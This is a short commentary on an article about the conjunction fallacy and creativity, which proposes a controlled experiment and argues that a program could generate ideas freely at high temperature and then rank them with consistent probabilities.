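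The article reports no experiment. A useful one would test whether people who commit the conjunction fallacy more often also have better ideas, after allowing for education and effort. Even if they did, a designer could let a program generate ideas at a high temperature and then use consistent probabilities to decide which are likely to work. This would also fit the article's account of creativity, in which people produce ideas freely and then evaluate them.
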